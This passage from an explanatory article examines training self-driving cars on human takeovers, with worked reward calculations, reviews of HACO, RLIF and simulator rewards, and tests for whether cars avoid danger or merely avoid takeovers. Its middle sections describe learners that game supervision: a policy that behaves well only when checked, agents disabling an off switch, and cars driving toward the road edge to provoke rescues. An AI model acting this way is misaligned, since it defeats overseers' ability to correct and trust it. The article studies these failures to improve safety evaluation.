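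Copying these recordings would reproduce the drivers' delays, so the researchers made alternative versions that start the correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, the version shifted by $\Delta$ is

$$p_\Delta(s)=p(s+\Delta)-p(\Delta)$$

Suppose a car drives straight at 10 metres a second, and after three seconds the driver takes over and steers left. A version of this path shifted 1.5 seconds earlier starts moving left after 15 metres instead of 30. That is appropriate if the driver was avoiding a pedestrian they noticed late, but if the driver was turning into a side street, the car would turn 15 metres too soon and hit the kerb. In the researchers' examples, some shifted paths left the road.

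They therefore added the model's own 32 plans as candidates, along with three random variants of each, stretched or shrunk along and across the road. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, this makes 134 candidates. The model's own plans are useful when the driver had no need to take over.

A separate network, the scorer, ranks the candidates. Part of its training rewards picking the candidate closest to the path the car actually took, with a tenth of the usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover. In those six seconds a second loss applies:

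$$\log\bigl(1+e^{\,s_{\text{rec}}-\tilde s}\bigr)$$

where $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average score of the alternatives. If the recorded path scores 2 and the alternatives 1, the loss is 1.31. If the recorded path scores 0, the loss is 0.31. The scorer learns that something about the recorded path was undesirable, but the loss does not name a better one.

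Here Ren and colleagues deliberately depart from *TakeAD*, which treats the recorded path as the preferred option and the model's plan as the rejected one. Shortly before a takeover, the recorded path combines the model's driving with a correction that may have come late, so it is doubtful that it should be preferred. Rejecting the model's plan is also doubtful, because the car carries out only the start of each six-second plan before replacing it. When Ren and colleagues trained the scorer on *TakeAD*-style pairs, the final model succeeded in 76.3 per cent of test scenes, compared with 81.4 per cent with their own loss.

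The loss still marks the recorded path as undesirable before every takeover, including needless ones. To reduce the harm this does, the researchers replaced a training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate beat the recorded path by a margin. In a sample of training data, this replaced about a third of the targets in that window. Without these limits, the share rose to 78 per cent and the success rate fell by two points. The researchers retrained only the part of the model that plans and selects paths.

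The test scenes came from takeover logs kept out of training. Software rebuilt each scene so it could generate camera and lidar data for wherever the car went. A run succeeded if the model's output was valid and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb. The table gives success rates in per cent over 587 scenes, with three of the five scene types.

| Model | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic |
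|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.9 | 86.9 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.3 | 84.9 | 38.8 | 63.8 |
| Paths improved by fixed rules for cost and safety | 71.9 | 81.6 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
| Planner trained directly on the scorer's ratings | 77.3 | 88.2 | 36.7 | 70.2 |
| Selected replacement paths | 81.6 | 92.7 | 51.0 | 72.3 |

Copying the recorded driving helped overall but made the car slightly worse at handling cut-ins, where a late reaction matters most. The longer shifts seem to have been important, since the success rate was 81.5 per cent with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds and 75.9 per cent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. Some of the differences are based on few scenes. The percentages for passing an obstacle imply only 49 scenes, so the gain over the deployed model there is five scenes.

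The test measures collisions, which is better evidence of safety than a lower takeover rate. But it leaves out much of what prompted the takeovers. Navigation problems made up 35.8 per cent of the raw logs, yet none of the five scene types is about navigation, and the researchers' listed checks do not include whether the car goes the right way. Other traffic also repeats its recorded movements, so an oncoming driver never brakes or swerves in response to the car.

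### What companies say they do

The paper by Ren and colleagues is the closest of these publications to a carmaker's own account. One of its two corresponding authors lists an address at Chang'an, a Chinese carmaker, and employees of a Chang'an company also worked on *TakeAD*. Ren and colleagues describe logging on production vehicles but do not separate customers' takeovers from those of safety testers. They present over-the-air updates as a possible next step, so it is unconfirmed whether any customer's car runs a model trained this way.

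Researchers at Xiaomi's car division worked on *Learning from Mistakes*, but it uses simulated takeovers, so it does not show that Xiaomi trains on its customers' takeovers. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a simulator trained on millions of eight-second clips from the onboard logs of a production driving system. These clips are fleet data, but they do not necessarily include takeovers.

A car without a driver produces no takeovers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes software, the Waymo Critic, that the company uses to find undesirable driving on the road and in simulation. The Critic checks safety, compliance with traffic law, and comfort. It is unconfirmed whether Waymo also trains on takeovers from test drives with a safety driver. These few publications do not show how common it is for carmakers to train on takeovers from cars already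 in use.

### Explicit rewards in a simulator

A takeover log shows what one driver did once. In a simulator, a car can try the same scene many times and crash without hurting anyone, while software scores each attempt by a written rule. NVIDIA offers a framework for this, AlpaGym, which connects a driving model to its simulator AlpaSim. In the simulator, each braking or steering decision changes what happens next. The example reward in its guide is

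$$R=\text{progress}-10\,\text{collision}-5\,\text{off-road}-0.01\,\text{distance from the recorded path}$$

It does not include anyone's decision to take over. Engineers have to choose the weights instead, and the guide advises them to add terms for the failures they observe.

Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) relies even more heavily on simulation. Its first model, DriveRL, starts with random behaviour and learns entirely by reinforcement learning, using exact positions instead of camera images. Recorded drives supply only the starting scenes and the goals. The model receives a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. At every step it also receives a small reward, which is the product of six scores, including lane keeping, comfort, speeding and time to collision. A zero on any one score makes the reward for that step zero.

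Training DriveRL took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which ran up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once and produced roughly 330 years of driving. A second model that uses only camera images then learned to copy DriveRL's paths. Copying DriveRL instead of human drivers did not by itself improve the score on the NAVSIM benchmark, which was 93.6, compared with 93.9 with human paths. The score rose to 94.4 when the training paths also included DriveRL's drives to other goals in the same scenes, which a recording of one human drive cannot provide.

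Developers have good reasons to prefer this to learning on the road. Kendall and colleagues faced the problem that takeovers become rarer as the car improves, but here engineers can generate failures at will. The rule triggers immediately and without lapses, and it applies only to the learner's driving, with no safety driver's rescues mixed in. Engineers can also measure what happens if nobody intervenes. *CLEAR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models in many parallel simulations, adds that a mismatch between recorded and actual driving weakens cloned policies.

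But the rule rewards only what engineers put into it. *AXE* (2026) reports that a planner fine-tuned in AlpaSim on 1,761 scenes may run red lights because its training labels do not include the state of the lights. A safety driver would have taken over the first time it tried to run one. The criteria also left out comfort.

Scores can also mislead. With extra simulated data, the camera model in *DriveZero* scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human driver's 94.8. The model scored higher because it made more progress, but it scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and 99.4 for staying on the road, while the human driver had perfect scores on both. *DriveZero* also reports that DriveRL ran on a small fleet in real traffic and describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road, but gives no takeover rate there.

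The simulator may also be wrong. NVIDIA researchers note that simulators rebuilt from recordings are limited by what the recordings captured. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) finds that simulators learned from real driving fail in dangerous situations, because real driving contains few of them. Takeover logs would not fix this, because they show the moments before a possible crash but not the crash, which the driver prevented.

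Engineers can still use takeovers to choose which scenes to train on. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier system, DRARL, that identifies the likely reasons for takeovers and generates similar situations in a simulator for further training. Training then uses an explicit reward to score the driving, so a driver's late or clumsy correction matters less. Engineers can still find the right scene from a late takeover, and training on a needless one uses some extra computing time.

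The Substack kashyap7x describes a related system that rebuilds scenes from driving logs, generates cut-ins and near-misses in them, and trains a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a takeover, but one such drive is weak evidence of the long-run takeover rate.

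## What each training signal rewards

An explicit crash penalty and a takeover penalty can lead a car to different choices. In a hypothetical example, a car reaches a junction where it can either make a hard turn across traffic or take a longer route.

| | Hard turn | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Progress earned | 20 units | 16 units |
| Chance that the driver takes over | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of a crash if nobody acted | 1% | 0.2% |

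### A price on takeovers and a price on crashes

Suppose the reward is progress minus a penalty of $\lambda$ units for each takeover. On average the turn scores $20-0.10\lambda$ and the detour $16-0.01\lambda$, so the learner takes the detour when

$$\lambda>\frac{20-16}{0.10-0.01}\approx 44.4$$

If instead nobody supervises the car and each crash costs $C$ units, it takes the detour when

$$C>\frac{20-16}{0.01-0.002}=500$$

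If a developer thinks a crash is as bad as losing 300 units of progress, the turn is worth 17 units and the detour 15.4, so the developer would want the car to turn. With a takeover penalty of 100, the turn scores 10 and the detour 15, so the car takes the detour. It avoids the turn because the turn makes drivers nervous, much as Kendall and colleagues feared would happen with right turns in Britain.

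The developer could try to base the takeover penalty on how often a takeover prevents a crash. At the turn, at most one takeover in ten does, so with $C$ at 300 the penalty there should be no more than 30 units. On the detour, up to one in five does, so the penalty there could be as high as 60. Those two penalties give the correct scores of 17 and 15.4. A single penalty for both routes can lead to the right choice only by luck. If it exceeds 1,600, even the detour scores below zero, and the learner does best by staying parked.

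If a takeover ends the run, the learner loses the value of the rest of the trip, $V$. If it keeps the progress from the manoeuvre itself, the turn scores $20+0.90V$ and the detour $16+0.99V$, so the threshold is again 44.4 units, but it now applies to how much of the trip is left. At the same junction and in the same traffic, the car turns with 30 units left and takes the detour with 60. If the takeover also cancels the progress from the manoeuvre, the threshold falls to 24. Discounting limits this effect. If the reward for the rest of the trip is one unit per step and the discount factor is 0.9, $V$ never exceeds 10 units, so the car always turns.

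Under a cap on takeovers, the best policy chooses randomly between the turn and the detour. If the cap is 0.05 takeovers per junction, the policy turns 44 per cent of the time, and the multiplier that enforces the cap settles at 44.4, where the two routes score the same. If the cap covers the whole trip, the choice also depends on takeovers elsewhere, so a car that has used up its allowance at a motorway merge has to take the detour.

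### The same choice without a reward for progress

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 for each takeover and none for progress. The turn scores −0.10 and the detour −0.01, so the car takes the detour even if it lasts an hour. Staying parked scores 0, which is higher than either. Their theorem rules this out only if the human also takes over when the car makes too little progress.

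Copying corrections does not assign a score to either route. The corrections begin partway through the turn, so they teach the learner to finish it. The learner's choice of route depends on what the human did at the junction in the original demonstrations, regardless of whether drivers take over 10 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

The objective that Spencer and colleagues set for Expert Intervention Learning counts departures from good-enough driving, so it favours the detour, again regardless of progress. However, the hinge penalties they use in training can give both routes the same cost. Suppose the window before a takeover reaches back to the junction, and the learner's sensors show no difference between the turns that go badly and the rest. The decision to turn is then labelled bad 10 per cent of the time and good enough 90 per cent. With a margin of 1 on either side of a threshold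 of 0, the total penalty is smallest when the cost is −1, because most of the labels are good enough. The detour, with 1 per cent bad labels, also gets −1. The costs would differ only if drivers took over in more than half of the turns.

Under Proxy Value Propagation, the car's preferred route can change during training, because the method stops lowering the value of the approach to a takeover once the learner has copied the correction. With no discounting, and a score of 0 for driving through the junction without a takeover, the turn at first scores −0.10 and the detour −0.01, so the car prefers the detour. Later the scores become +0.10 and +0.01, and the car prefers the turn. That may be right if the corrections fixed the fault, but the scores would be the same if the corrections were clumsy. HACO also subtracts a takeover cost, which favours the detour by about 0.09 if each takeover costs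 1. Nothing fixes the scale of HACO's proxy values, so the arithmetic cannot show whether the takeover cost outweighs their effect.

| Signal | Turn | Detour | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash cost $C$, nobody supervising | $20-0.01C$ | $16-0.002C$ | Detours if $C$ is above 500 |
| Takeover penalty $\lambda$ | $20-0.10\lambda$ | $16-0.01\lambda$ | Detours if $\lambda$ is above 44.4 |
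| Run ends at a takeover | $20+0.90V$ | $16+0.99V$ | Detours if more than 44.4 units of trip remain |
| Takeover cap of 0.05 | 0.10 takeovers | 0.01 takeovers | Turns 44% of the time |
| −1 per takeover (RLIF) | −0.10 | −0.01 | Detours, or stays parked |
| Copying corrections | No score | No score | Follows the demonstrations |
| Expert Intervention Learning, objective (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.01 | Detours |
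| Expert Intervention Learning, hinge penalties with a margin (lower is better) | −1 | −1 | No preference |
| Proxy Value Propagation, early then late | −0.10, then +0.10 | −0.01, then +0.01 | Detours, then turns |

Only the first row contains the chance of a crash.

### Danger that the driver does not notice

The example assumes that the driver takes over more often where the danger is greater. In general there are four possible cases.

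| | Driver takes over | Driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Caught: the car drifts towards a cyclist and the driver steers away | Missed: the car passes a van at 50 kilometres an hour with a child hidden behind it |
| No danger | Needless: the driver takes the wheel before a merge that the car would have managed | Quiet: the car drives well and the driver leaves it alone |

Training on takeovers works as intended when the safety driver takes over in response to real danger, and usually when there is no danger and the driver doesn't intervene. The training signals fail in different ways when the driver misses a danger and when the driver takes over unnecessarily.

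| Signal | Needless takeover | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, ended run or cap | Same charge as for a caught danger | No charge, and the car keeps its progress |
| Copying corrections | The car learns a correction it did not need | The car learns nothing |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Sound driving gets the label "bad" | Dangerous driving gets the label "good enough" |
| Proxy values | The sound command gets a low score | The dangerous command gets whatever value later driving has |
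| Crash cost in a simulator without a driver | No charge | A charge whenever the car crashes, if the simulator includes the hazard |

Missed danger is a more serious problem than needless takeovers. Needless takeovers make the car too cautious, which developers can see in its driving. But a pass with a one-in-200 chance of a collision usually ends without incident, and its log looks the same as one of uneventful driving. If the car is rewarded for progress and makes more of it by passing faster, training also encourages such passes.

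Suppose the detour in the example runs past a school with parked cars along the kerb, which raises its chance of a crash from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, while drivers still take over 1 per cent of the time. The turn is now the better route at any crash cost, but a takeover penalty above 44.4 still makes the car take the detour. A danger this large would probably cause a crash within a few hundred detours, and developers would notice it. But if the detour caused only one crash in 100,000 drives, a test fleet might never have one.

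### Learners whose commands a human replaces

These calculations assume that the learner responds to the average reward its driving earns, including when drivers take over. Whether it does depends on the algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners want the boxes brought in. At the junction, nervous drivers play the same role as the rain.

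Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt its training, it ends up acting as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. For two common algorithms, the answer depends on one term in the update. Q-learning moves the value of an action towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

which uses the best next action, whoever chooses the one that is carried out. Sarsa, an otherwise similar algorithm, uses

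$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{exec}})$$

which includes the human's action during an interruption. Under the conditions of the proof, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes so if it uses an action drawn from its own policy in place of the executed one.

In one counter-example, a learner can earn 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it. It can instead go to a place where it can earn 1 at every step, but where a human forces it, at least half the time, to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2. Interruptions reduce the second to less than 1.75, so a learner that takes them into account chooses the first.

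Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so the human's override must sometimes fail. One valid schedule lets an override fail at step $t$ with probability $c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 0.1, a car would still ignore about 0.7 per cent of takeovers after a million steps, which is unacceptable on a public road. The proof covers only finite tables of situations, not neural networks, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible.

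Under this theory, a Q-learner, like the crash-cost calculation, would value the hard turn as if there were no safety driver. But it would have to crash to learn that the turn has a 1 per cent chance of a crash.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to overrides that depend on the learner's whole policy, not just the current situation. They distinguish two ways a learner can work around supervision: moving to situations where overrides are rarer, and changing its policy so that the same situation triggers fewer of them.

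They tested this with a small decision problem. The learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the learner's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task, and the learner gets −3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the rules of the task.

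| Algorithm | Task it chooses | What it does in simulation | What it does in reality | Reward on its chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with its own next action | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

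Sarsa trained on the executed action behaves like a car that takes the detour because drivers interrupt it less there. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward, found a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor checks it. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning arguably preferable even though it earns less reward, because its attempts to exploit the flaw remain visible to the supervisor. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same model, notes that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal for the learner, which suggests that methods that search harder for reward are more likely to take the mechanism into account.

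An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores other changes to its actions. In a second test, a learner could drink whisky that made its later movements partly random. The two algorithms that ignored overrides left their off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A steering motor that wears out during training would be a comparable change for a car.

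The results for Q-learning do not apply when a takeover ends the run or carries a penalty, because the takeover then changes the reward itself and Q-learning avoids it as a loss. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning learns to allow for overrides if engineers log the command the learner proposed and treat the override as part of how the world responds. In such a log from a car, steering towards the kerb would lead back to the middle of the lane, because the driver corrects the course every time. SOAR-Flow avoids this by attributing results to the executed action and counting corrections against the proposed one.

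HACO shows the limits of Langlois and Everitt's theory. Its value update uses the executed action and the learner's own next command, so under the theory the learner should ignore overrides. Yet Li and colleagues report that a learner trained on the proxy value without the takeover cost failed when it had to drive alone. One likely reason is that a rejected command is never carried out, so the log has no record of its consequences and the network has to estimate them. Another is that the takeovers supply the values, whereas the theory assumes a reward that does not depend on the supervisor.

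### Eight checks on a reward function

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks for finding errors in reward functions. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including Kendall and colleagues' paper, and examined ten of the others in detail.

People would readily rank a car that stays parked above one that crashes halfway through its trip. Knox and colleagues checked whether reward functions give the same ranking, and of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher reward. They did not run this check on Kendall and colleagues' reward, but without discounting, it gives 50 to a run that ends halfway through a 100-unit trip and 0 to a parked car. A takeover penalty would have to exceed 50 to reverse this, so a penalty of 45 would make the car avoid the hard turn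 but would not keep it parked. That is reasonable for a supervised test drive, where a takeover harms nobody, but not if the takeover stands for a crash the car will have once the driver has gone.

Another check asks how often a car could crash before the reward function would prefer that it stay parked. If a successful trip is worth $D$ units, each crash costs $C$, and crashes happen halfway on average, the two options are equal when a share $p$ of trips succeed:

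$$0=p\,D+(1-p)\left(\tfrac{D}{2}-C\right)$$

Solving this gives one crash for every $C$ units of progress, if $C$ is at least half of $D$. If a unit is 100 metres, a crash cost of 500 units permits one crash every 50 kilometres. That is far too lenient, but in line with published practice. Knox and colleagues found that none of the nine reward functions required driving as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest permitted about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for such drivers.

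Knox and colleagues suggest stating every part of the reward in money. If a unit of progress is worth 10 cents to a passenger, a crash cost of 500 units is 50 dollars, whereas the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. At any realistic crash cost, the learner in the example should neither turn nor take the detour without a safety driver, since even the detour scores below zero once $C$ exceeds 8,000. A high crash cost can also trap a learner in a policy of never moving. To avoid this, they suggest starting with a competent policy or gradually raising the weight on collisions to its true value during training.

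A takeover penalty also fails Knox and colleagues' check for rewards that guide how the learner drives instead of measuring what happened. Thirteen of the 19 publications had such rewards, for example for staying near the middle of the lane. During testing, a takeover matters in itself because it takes the driver's time and attention, but a car without a safety driver has no takeovers, so for that car the penalty is only a stand-in for danger. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping such terms separate from the true reward and reporting both totals.

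The remaining checks raise further problems:

- Loopholes. Kendall and colleagues' reward for forward speed pays as much for circling a roundabout as for reaching a destination.
- Missing outcomes. If drivers do not take over when the car brakes hard, the learner is indifferent to hard braking.
- The same outcome counted twice. With 30 units of trip left, ending the run does not make the car avoid the turn, and neither does a penalty of 20. Together they cost 50 units, and the car takes the detour.
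- Tuning by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the car drove well. An engineer who raises $\lambda$ past 44.4 would see takeovers fall tenfold, from 10 to 1 per cent, while the danger falls only fivefold.
- Incomplete descriptions. Only one of the ten publications examined in detail gave its reward, discount factor, stopping rule and step length in full.

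*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the design of rewards for driving still receives too little attention. It adds that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, which are hard to include in a fixed formula.

### When a driver's judgement is good enough

Supporters of takeover signals can argue that a competent driver's judgement may be the best available measure of danger. Nobody can directly measure the chance of a crash on a public road, and simulators leave out some hazards. Drivers also adjust to conditions without a written rule, for instance by taking over sooner on ice.

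Takeovers are also far more frequent than crashes, so developers can learn from them faster and more safely. By a common statistical standard (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level), developers would need about 100 drives on each route to show that drivers take over more often at the turn than on the detour. To show that the turn causes more crashes, they would need about 1,500 unsupervised drives on each route, with about 18 crashes.

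The reply holds only if drivers notice the danger, which requires attention and a clear view, and if the ratio of takeovers to danger is constant. If drivers on both routes took over ten times for every crash that would otherwise happen, the detour's takeover rate would be 2 per cent, and the car would avoid the turn once the takeover penalty reached 50 units, a tenth of the 500-unit threshold for crashes. A takeover penalty set at a tenth of the crash cost would then always give the right choice between the two routes. In the original example, the thresholds don't match because the ratio is ten at the turn and five on the detour.

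Training the drivers can make the ratio more even. In Spencer and colleagues' tests on a real model car, the human supervisor had practised taking over at about the same time to collision everywhere on the course. Among untrained drivers, the ratio also varies from person to person. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious driver can worsen a car's takeover record while improving its collision record.

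The driver must also judge progress, or the reward must cover it separately. The driver's judgement must also remain reliable as the car learns. A driver may judge ordinary driving well, including the learner's early mistakes, but training changes the learner's driving specifically to prompt fewer takeovers. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, to warn against rewarding behaviour that is only correlated with good driving. As a learner trains longer with the same group of drivers, a lack of takeovers by those drivers becomes weaker evidence that it is safe.

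## Checking whether a trained car avoids danger or only avoids takeovers

HACO, Li and colleagues' method for learning from corrections without a reward function, penalizes the learner more for a takeover the more its command differs from the human's. When the researchers used a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover instead, the trained car, driving alone in the simulator, stayed at its starting point and never reached a destination. Yet it averaged only 0.42 collisions per test drive, fewer than any trained policy in their main comparison. The full method averaged 0.79 collisions but reached the destination in 83 per cent of drives.

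In another variant, Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost altogether. This car drove straight towards the edge of the road, never reached a destination, and had 1.07 collisions per drive, not counting departures from the road. The researchers attribute this to the incentive to provoke rescues, which they had warned about, and nobody rescued the car in the tests.

### Other explanations for the two failures

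The researchers suggest that late takeovers may have caused the car to stay still, because the fixed penalty is as large for a recovery that has already begun as for a real fault. The learner then cannot tell which driving was wrong, and standing still is the only behaviour that is rarely penalized.

An earlier result from the same group supports this explanation. In EGPO, the predecessor of HACO, the supervisor was a neural network that reacted without delay, and the car completed most test drives even with a cap on takeovers and no driving reward. But a cap allows some takeovers, and the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is inconclusive. A cleaner experiment would train HACO with the fixed cost and use a program that never reacts late as the supervisor. If that car also failed to move, late takeovers could not be the cause.

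HACO's takeover penalty may also have contributed. It applies only to the first step of each takeover, so a car that stands still until a person drives it the whole way gets a penalty of 1, while a car that needs five short corrections gets 5. Li and colleagues do not say how often the supervisor had to get the stationary car moving, or explain how a stationary car collides. Other traffic may have run into it, and its average test return of 23, compared with 349 for the full method, suggests that it moved a little in some scenes.

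Takeover counts from training would help explain why the car drove to the edge. If it had been benefiting from rescues, takeovers should have stayed frequent and clustered near the edge. The published results for this variant include only return, collisions and success.

Each variant was also trained only once, with one person supervising. The gap between 0 and 83 per cent is too large to come from luck in the test drives, but a single training run can fail for reasons unrelated to the change under study. In the same paper, the success rate of one standard reinforcement-learning method had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between runs.

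### Similar cases in later work

Two later papers build on HACO and repeat the experiment. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) presents PE-RLHF, which chooses between the human's command and a rule-based driving model's command during a takeover. The table gives the success rate and, after the comma, the number of violations per test drive.

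| Version | HACO | HAIM-DRL | PE-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83%, 0.79 | 85%, 0.76 | 85%, 0.47 |
| Without the cost based on differing commands | 0%, 0.42 | 2%, 0.44 | 46%, 2.93 |
| Without any takeover cost | 0%, 1.07 | 2%, 1.05 | 32%, 3.67 |
| Fewer takeovers | 40%, 0.87 | 40%, 0.87 | 58%, 2.41 |

The HAIM-DRL results add little independent evidence. *HAIM-DRL* describes the same behaviour, with one car standing still and the other driving to the boundary, but its figures are nearly identical to HACO's, including a success rate of 0.397 in both papers when the human took over less often. Separate single runs with different people would rarely agree so closely.

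A poorly designed takeover cost made all three methods perform worse, but only two of the cars stopped moving. The PE-RLHF car kept driving, which is evidence against a general rule that such a cost makes cars stop. Without the cost based on differing commands, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour instead of 22, still reached its destination in almost half of the drives, and had more violations than with the full method. The rule-based model may have kept it moving, and PE-RLHF begins with human demonstrations, so the learner could already pull away. These variants were also trained only once.

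### When the rescues teach slow driving

The full version of HACO had a milder problem. Li and colleagues report that their cars drove slowly and often yielded at junctions, which they attribute to the supervisor usually slowing the car down to rescue it. If they are right, the cars learned to drive slowly from the corrections themselves and would do so even if takeovers were not penalized.

Some figures fit this account. HACO and a standard reinforcement-learning method had nearly the same success rate, but HACO's average return, which includes a reward for speed, was 349, compared with 387 for the other method. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, cars trained with HACO averaged 19 kilometres an hour in tests when an experienced simulator user had supervised them and 13 when a beginner had.

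Slow cars are not necessarily cautious in every respect. In the same tests, HACO's cars were slower than the reinforcement-learning baselines, which averaged 26 to 31 kilometres an hour, but they did overtake other vehicles. The baselines never overtook, and they often waited for all the surrounding traffic to pass before pulling away. In one drive that *HAIM-DRL* analyses, HACO's car braked abruptly to a standstill three times, which is unpleasant and possibly dangerous for the vehicles behind.

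To find out whether a slow car is responding to danger, engineers can compare its speed near parked vehicles, crossings and cyclists with its speed on empty stretches of the same road. A car that has learned to avoid danger should slow down mainly near the hazards, while one that has learned only that drivers take over less often at low speed will probably drive slowly everywhere.

### Six tests and how to read them

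The tests below start with the ones that need the least equipment. No single test is enough, because a car can pass one of them for the wrong reason.

| Test | Points to avoiding takeovers | Points to avoiding danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drive without the human | Violations rise sharply, or the car stops making progress | Violations stay as rare as under supervision |
| Report progress beside violations | Violations fall because the car drives less, or avoids hard manoeuvres | Violations per kilometre fall on the same routes |
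| Simulate what would have followed each takeover | Takeovers fall, but simulated collisions per kilometre do not | Both fall |
| Search undisturbed stretches for near misses | Near misses without a takeover become more common | Near misses fall, with and without takeovers |
| Change the supervisor | Only the drivers who supervised training take over less | New drivers also take over less |
| Add hazards the supervisor cannot see | The car hits them, or passes hiding places at full speed | The car slows down or keeps more distance |

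### Driving without the human

HACO, HAIM-DRL and PE-RLHF all tested their cars in simulation without a supervisor, on scenes the cars had not trained on. This test can expose a car that relies on rescues by the supervisor, but not one that avoids takeovers by taking detours, because detours also work without a supervisor.

Removing the driver on a real road is dangerous. Kelly and colleagues partly solved this problem by using simulated parked cars, which the policy could hit without harm while a safety driver watched for real hazards. They had to halt some runs when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area.

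Their HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures on five layouts. To see how much this proves, suppose that the car fails in a share $p$ of trials and that the trials are independent. It then completes $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5 per cent:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

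The approximation works well for about 20 trials or more.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A car that fails 45 per cent of trials would still complete five in a row about one time in 20, so five clean trials do not rule out a failure rate that high. In 300 trials, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

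The same calculation works for distance. The simulation-trained policy that drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a takeover could still need one every 67 kilometres. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a developer would need to drive it about 300 million kilometres without one. The remaining tests therefore measure signs of danger that appear sooner.

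The bound assumes that trials are independent, but in road tests they often aren't. Gao and colleagues warn that trials that share a setup, operator or continuous run may be correlated. If a developer drives 50 times through each of six junctions, and each junction is either always easy or always hard for the car, the 300 drives amount to six trials. The upper bound on the share of junctions where the car fails is then 39 per cent.

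Developers also have to choose the number of test drives in advance and report all of them. A car that fails in 10 per cent of drives has a 59 per cent chance of completing five without a failure. If developers restart the count after every failure and stop once the car completes five in a row without one, they will almost certainly get that result eventually, even without improving the car.

### Progress beside violations

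*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* reports distance, speed and number of overtakes alongside violations. The table shows four of the paper's policies. Violations per kilometre are average violations divided by average distance.

| Policy | Violations per drive | Distance per drive (m) | Violations per km | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.20 | 8 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a limit on collisions | 0.51 | 143 | 3.6 | 26.8 |
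| HACO | 1.45 | 174 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| PE-RLHF | 0.47 | 177 | 2.7 | 21.9 |

The cloned policy had the fewest violations per drive because it hardly moved. Per kilometre, it had about nine times as many as PE-RLHF.

The proposal is to compare return and success first, turn to violations and distance only if the policies are similar on both, and then consider speed and overtakes. This order quickly identifies a policy that keeps the car stationary. But followed strictly, it would rank a policy with a much higher success rate first even if that policy also hit more things, so it is better to show all the measures together.

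Distance alone also doesn't show whether a car is taking detours to avoid hard turns. Engineers can record how often the shortest route contained a difficult turn or merge and how often the car attempted it. If it attempted 90 per cent of such turns before training and 20 per cent afterwards, a fall in violations is weak evidence that it turns better. They should then compare violations before and after training on a fixed set of routes, with no detours allowed.

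### Simulating what would have followed each takeover

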